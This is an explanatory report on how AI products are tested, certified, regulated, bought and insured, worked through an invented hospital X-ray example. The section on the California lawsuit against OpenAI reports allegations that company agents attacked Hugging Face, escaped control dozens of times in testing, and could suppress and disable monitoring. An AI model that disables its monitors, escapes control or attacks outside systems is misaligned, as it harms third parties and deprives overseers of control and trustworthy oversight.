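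They illustrate the second with two medical studies that compared a neural network's AUC before and after a change. In one, researchers attacked a network that looks for kidney cancer on tissue slides, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a network to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on unused X-rays from Shenzhen and on American ones. Good results would support two very different claims of robustness, one about attacks and the other about images from another country.

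The tuberculosis study also shows that choosing a suitable test is not enough. The Shenzhen images had confirmed diagnoses, while the American ones were labelled for features associated with the disease. A drop in AUC could therefore come from the new patients or from the different definition of a case.

Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to set common terms and principles, and more detailed standards for particular fields. A radiology standard, for example, might list likely changes, such as new scanners and different doses, and recommend tests for each. They also propose a shared collection of methods that developers could add to between official updates. Standards bodies would maintain it, and the suggestions would not be binding. This safeguard matters because developers have a reason to suggest tests their own products will pass.

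The Commission's Joint Research Centre, by contrast, favours a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific rules only when strictly necessary, but also wants the requirements to be clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They are probably right about numerical limits, since no single error rate could suit both a shoplifting detector and X-ray software. But a general standard could still require every provider to state the object, behaviour, condition and pass mark before testing, as the hospitals did. It would take less time to write than dozens of detailed standards, and would at least give a notified body a precise claim to challenge.

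### How much of compliance is testing?

Buscemi and colleagues group the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements, divide these into 48 smaller ones, and suggest 66 methods for checking them. They label each method as a test or a control and record whether it applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

Of the 66 methods, 13 are tests and 53 are controls. The counts below come from their table entries and include a method more than once if it has several targets.

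| Target | Methods | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 17 | 6 |
| Model | 9 | 4 |
| Processes | 45 | 8 |
| Final product | 25 | 6 |

Even the 13 tests include tracking energy use and checking that data is encrypted. Several others check only whether the provider has done some testing. For example, the assessor checks whether anyone has attacked the system to find its weaknesses, but the method sets no minimum effort or acceptable success rate for those attacks.

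None of the 66 methods explicitly includes measuring how often the system is wrong. The closest are a review of the model's calibration and a check that the provider has compiled evidence on performance. An assessor could apply all 66 to the X-ray vendor and learn a great deal about its record-keeping, but still have to rely on the vendor's claim about the miss rate.

This is partly because the law asks for many procedures and documents. Buscemi and colleagues also say their list is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, and they deliberately leave out standards for particular products, such as medical devices. The list is useful for finding gaps in a technical file, as long as nobody treats a completed checklist as proof that the system performs well.

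Their case study has the same weakness. Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, is working with researchers on an AI system to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Engineers can overrule its decisions, and low-confidence cases go to a person. The researchers ran baseline models under heavy simulated traffic and tested the system with artificial attacks.

The case study gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of attacks. Some entries are still instructions, such as "provide the detection rate" and "ensure that a simpler system can take over if the main one fails". According to the entry on fairness, the team balanced the attack data to make the measured performance representative. But real attacks are presumably rare, so a balanced set could overstate the share of alerts that are correct, as it would for the X-ray software.

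Buscemi and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, so missing results are understandable. The case shows how a manufacturer might organise its evidence, but not yet what a regulator would decide after reading it.

Some evidence suggests that certifiers will accept statistical testing as well as paperwork. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, accepted statistical test evidence from QuantPi, which sells software for testing AI. The companies announced this themselves, and both have a commercial interest in it. Other certifiers can decide differently. A product failing its assessment because of statistical test evidence would better show that such evidence influences certifiers' decisions.

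### General-purpose models

The Commission itself supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and that the Commission gained enforcement powers, including fines, a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have extra time to comply.

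All developers must prepare technical documentation and tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale, must also evaluate their models, test them against attack, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or interference.

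In late August 2026, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. By October it was reviewing their replies about safety and security. It has not named the companies, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

The replies alone may not prove much, because they are a company's own account of its safeguards. If the information is insufficient, the Act allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to require the developer to provide access. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Whether it uses these powers will probably depend on whether its staff can recognise a weak answer. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 experts.

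Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Commission presents it as comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

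Some of the code's commitments concern the company's organisation rather than test results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. A regulator could check the budget and organisation chart fairly easily. To find out whether the arrangement works, it would have to look for a case where those people raised a concern and see whether the company delayed a release or changed a model.

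### Laws, audits and lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's assessment before sale, although it reviews some products, such as medical devices. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a regulator cannot use it to force a company to hand over evidence.

Illinois has an audit law, and California passed laws on auditors in 2026. These laws will help regulators only if auditors get enough access and can report unwelcome findings.

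Regulators can also act against a company for misleading the public. The FTC did this with Workado over its accuracy claim, and published test results contributed to the binding order. Such orders seem to be uncommon for the most capable general-purpose models, since the Belfer Center study found only one case of binding action.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and deceiving people about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct.

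According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

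The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments. Bonta's office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That count doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of test runs. But if agents escaped and OpenAI failed to notice, even a few cases would count against its promise of constant oversight, much as one missed knife counted against Evolv's promise to detect all weapons. The promise of strict controls is harder to disprove because "strict" sets no standard.

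Regulators can have difficulty getting the evidence. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in September. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations. The state says OpenAI supplied little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the case goes ahead, the state can seek more documents through the court, though this could take a long time.

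For now, Bonta is relying partly on OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures helped the state make its case, but it is unclear whether the state would have sued without them.

Using a company's own reports against it could make other developers more reluctant to publish bad results. This worry is reasonable where disclosure is voluntary, although companies that disclose nothing could also be sued if an outsider discovers the problem. The EU's duty to report serious incidents reduces the worry for models with systemic risk, because their developers would break the law by staying silent.

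## How customers and insurers use the evidence

Customers can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't share its test results, although they can't force it to hand them over, as some regulators can. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026) argues that AI buyers typically have no independent evidence that a product performs well. A car buyer can look up stopping distances and crash-test ratings, and a dealer who refused to provide them would lose business. An AI vendor can offer only a benchmark score, or little more than a promise, without losing business.

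Resaro, which led the paper, sells AI testing, so it benefits if buyers believe this. But people who depend on AI suppliers describe much the same problem. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten raised the problem of having to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith", and participants felt that even a site visit would not settle whether a company complied.

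### Buying the X-ray software

In the invented example, the hospitals first send the vendor their claim that the software misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs on adult X-rays from their own machines. They ask for the vendor's results from every site tested, separated by machine type, along with the software version and cut-off.

The vendor replies with test reports, instructions and certificates. The EU AI Act will require the instructions to state the product's accuracy, but the vendor prepares the full technical file for the authorities. The hospitals have to negotiate for anything else they want to see.

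Buyers then run the software on their own images before signing the contract, while they can still negotiate. A small clinic probably couldn't find 400 images of collapsed lungs or pay specialists to check the labels. Partnership on AI and Resaro warn of a two-tier market, in which the organisations least able to absorb a failure are also least able to test for one. Buying as a group helps, provided each hospital still sees its own results.

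The contract should turn the vendor's claim into an obligation, and a percentage alone is not enough for that. In a test of 400 collapsed lungs, the software passes if it misses 12 or fewer, because the vendor has to show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%. If the hospitals later repeat the test, they need at least 28 misses to show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%. With 13 to 27 misses, neither side can prove its case. The contract therefore has to specify the number of cases, the number of misses that triggers a remedy, and the remedy itself, such as a free replacement or the right to cancel. It should also give the hospitals the right to run new tests.

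Governments can make testing a condition of using AI. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. An agency that can't examine the model can send it inputs and check the outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The second option is weaker because the vendor could tune its software to the test data. Partnership on AI recommends wider use of assurance requirements in government procurement and funding.

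### Reading an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A vendor's sales pack may include a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Kim and colleagues class the standard with guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. A buyer can learn a good deal from the certificate by checking four things.

| Item | What to check | In the invented example |
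|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Does the certificate cover the company and offices that make the product? | It covers the vendor's head office, but not the contractor that labels its images |
| Scope | Which activities did the auditor examine? | "Design and support of imaging software", with no product version or miss rate |
| Certifier | Who issued it, and has an accreditation body checked the certifier? | An accredited certifier, which the vendor chose and paid |
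| Dates | When did the auditor do the work, and when does the certificate expire? | The audit took place before the current version of the software existed |

The buyer can also ask for the vendor's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and explains any it has left out. A working procedure for announcing software changes gives the hospitals more reason to expect notice of the next change, but it isn't evidence that the software misses fewer collapsed lungs.

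The blog SimeonOnSecurity points out that attackers still breach companies certified to ISO 27001, the standard's older counterpart for information security. Some of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed doubted the audits themselves. They described bonuses that depended on passing, and auditors who discussed problems with the company before writing the official report. Two wanted certificates that could be checked with numbers. The researchers interviewed fifteen people from their own networks, so the study can't show how common these practices are, but a buyer can reasonably ask to see the auditor's findings as well as the certificate.

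### Three assessments by Resaro

Resaro's AI Solutions Quality Index grades a product from A to E on each of about fifteen measures, such as accuracy and security. It does not combine the grades into one score.

In 2026 the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg planned a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about crime statistics, which it had previously published as a PDF of several hundred pages. The launch was due a few weeks before a state election. Resaro graded the chatbot on twelve measures, including factual accuracy, bias, and resistance to hidden instructions in one message or across several. The minister received the twelve grades, while ministry staff could check individual prompts to see where the chatbot failed and whether those failures mattered. The minister approved the launch, and Partnership on AI and Resaro report that the chatbot has since performed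 as expected.

They don't publish the grades, so an outsider can't tell whether the chatbot did well or the ministry accepted a poor result. They also don't report whether any grade would have stopped the launch.

In the second example, a legal research service used a language model to answer lawyers' questions from a collection of cases and statutes. Resaro measured the share of statements in each answer that the retrieved sources supported, and the service scored highly. But it often failed to retrieve the most relevant sources in its collection, so a lawyer could check every citation, find them all accurate, and still miss the most relevant case. The operator's engineers then knew to work on the search rather than the model.

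Resaro tested software that prioritises abnormal chest X-rays at outpatient clinics. It compared the software with a practising radiologist, examined how the cut-off affected the balance between missed cases and false alarms, and reviewed how cases passed from the software to radiologists. The healthcare provider then ran a pilot at one clinic. Comparison with a single radiologist is weak evidence because radiologists differ. Another hospital also can't use the result without error rates.

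### Do labels persuade people?

Many customers will never read a test report, so some organisations offer a label instead. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about imagined uses of AI. Participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, then rated it again after being told it had earned a label. In high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis and hiring, average trust rose by 9.1 points, from 49.4 to 58.5. In low-stakes uses, such as music recommendations, it rose by 6.6 points.

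The same people gave both ratings, so some may have raised the second because they guessed what the researchers expected. The label made people more willing to trust an AI's diagnoses, even though it covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users but not accuracy. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that accuracy was missing and worried about "blind trust".

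Later studies disagree about whether labels work. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

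*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which labels increased both trust and people's stated intention to use AI. Seeing a labelled system also made participants trust an unlabelled one less. That reaction could be sensible if every good product had a label, but while labels are rare, it mostly penalises companies that have not applied for one.

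*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 520 people imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to let a financial adviser invest. They were also asked how much they trusted the adviser. One group had an automated adviser with no quality assurance, a second had one with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it followed the client's preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

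| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum entrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Automated, TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Automated, mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three automated advisers were small enough to be due to chance. The proof's one clear effect was to make people more confident that they understood how the adviser worked. Participants also read that the TÜV certificate did not guarantee that the adviser worked correctly. The label would be misleading without this warning, but the warning may have weakened the certificate's effect.

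Learning how the investment had turned out changed people's trust far more than the type of assurance did. According to the AI vendor OwnYourAI, which summarises a separate user study, people lost more trust in an unreliable system if it had a certificate, because they had expected more of it. A certificate may therefore win customers for a poor product only briefly.

### Trust that follows the evidence

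Trust is justified if it depends on evidence about the claim and would have been lower if the evidence had been worse. A label can reassure people equally about a good product and a bad one. To test whether a label creates justified trust or just reassures people regardless of quality, an experiment needs to include both kinds of product and measure whether people choose the good ones more often.

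*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 330 people, who earned about 10 pence for each correct answer. Participants judged 30 cases, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each case, they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers set good systems to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, and assumed that people alone would be right about 55% of the time. A third of the bad systems still had a high accuracy score, like software that does well on a benchmark but badly in a hospital.

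Some participants saw the accuracy scores and others saw only the systems' names. With these settings, a participant who picked at random could expect the following results.

| Bad systems out of ten | Correct, any system | Correct, systems with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

When six systems are bad, using AI is worse than deciding alone without the score, but better with it. When nine are bad, most high-scoring systems are bad too, so people are better off ignoring all the systems.

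In the experiment, participants who saw the scores avoided bad systems much more often, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The scores improved their choices without increasing their overall use of AI, which is what justified trust should look like. The scores helped less when nearly all the systems were bad.

Even when 30 participants could see exactly which system was good, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to it. They may have disliked the risk or preferred to decide for themselves. A hospital could likewise have excellent evidence and still find that its radiologists don't use the software.

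The participants in these experiments weren't procurement staff and didn't buy an AI product. A more relevant trial would give hospital buyers reports on two products, one of which fails on portable machines, and count how many choose the other.

### How insurers could price on test results

An insurer has a reason to read test results carefully, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. For the X-ray software, its expected payout each year is

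*N* × *m* × *c* × *S*

where *N* is the number of patients with a collapsed lung, *m* is the miss rate, *c* is the share of misses that lead to a successful claim, and *S* is the average payment. Suppose the hospitals see 1,000 such patients a year and an average claim costs €200,000. The hospitals' test gives a miss rate of 3% and an upper bound of 4.8%, but nobody knows *c*.

| Misses that lead to a claim | Expected payout at 3% missed | Expected payout at 4.8% missed |
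|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €6,000 | €9,600 |
| 1 in 200 | €30,000 | €48,000 |
| 1 in 50 | €120,000 | €192,000 |

Uncertainty about the miss rate changes the payout by a factor of 1.6, and uncertainty about claims by a factor of 20. Testing more X-rays would reduce only the smaller uncertainty. To estimate *c*, the insurer needs records of past claims, and new products have few. If it insured 50 hospitals for a year without a claim, then by the rule of three, the true claim rate could still be up to about 6% per hospital per year. By the time the insurer has better data, the vendor may have replaced the model.

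The insurer also has to work out which losses the software caused, because radiologists still read every X-ray and some patients would have waited too long even without the software.

Insurers can usually cover one customer's loss with other customers' premiums because few customers claim at once. But if 200 insured hospitals use the same model and the vendor releases a faulty update, they could all claim in the same month. Separate tests at each hospital before the update would not reveal this risk. The insurer could limit it by capping its total payout for claims involving any one vendor, or by requiring hospitals to install updates at different times.

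Test results can still affect the terms of a policy. An insurer could cover only the tested version on fixed machines, charge less if the hospitals monitor misses, or refuse to pay if they skipped an agreed retest. AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published in 2025, links insurance to technical tests and checks on procedures. It is for AI agents, so it would be a poor fit for X-ray software.

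Other insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The X-ray software only classifies images, so these exclusions should not affect it, but a broader exclusion for any use of AI would. The hospitals need to check their own policy as well as the vendor's. They also shouldn't treat insurance as proof of safety, because an insurer can make money on a risky product if the premium is high enough or the maximum payout low enough.

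### The statement a hospital buyer should receive

Partnership on AI and Resaro point out that lawyers and executives often can't interpret technical scores, even though they help decide what to buy. Kim and colleagues' scheme includes a template for assurance reports, based on accounting practice. For a purchase like this one, the buyer also needs a summary short enough to read before a meeting, with the full results attached. The summary for the invented hospitals could look like this.

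| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | Chest X-ray software, in the named version and at the installed cut-off |
| Scope | Finding collapsed lungs on adult X-rays from fixed machines at the hospitals tested |
| Model result | **Pass.** It missed 7 of 340 collapsed lungs (2.1%). The true rate is probably no higher than 3.8%, and the limit is 5%. |
| System result | **Fail.** Across all machines, radiologists see an estimated 86% of collapsed lungs in time, and the hospitals require 90%. The main cause is late reading of alerts, especially at night. |
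| Not covered | Portable machines, on which the software missed 5 of 60; children; other diseases; other hospitals; deliberate attacks; the share of flags that are correct in ordinary use |
| Who tested it | The hospitals, at their own expense. The vendor could correct factual errors but could not change or remove results. |
| Conditions of use | Radiologists continue to read every X-ray. The hospitals do not rely on flags for portable images, and they fix the delays before relying on the alerts. |
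| Expiry | Twelve months after the test, or earlier if anyone changes the software, the cut-off, an X-ray machine or its image processing |

The twelve-month period is a judgement, and a hospital that often upgrades its machines might choose six months. The vendor will probably want to quote only the third row in its advertising. The hospitals can prevent this by allowing the vendor to publish the statement only in full.
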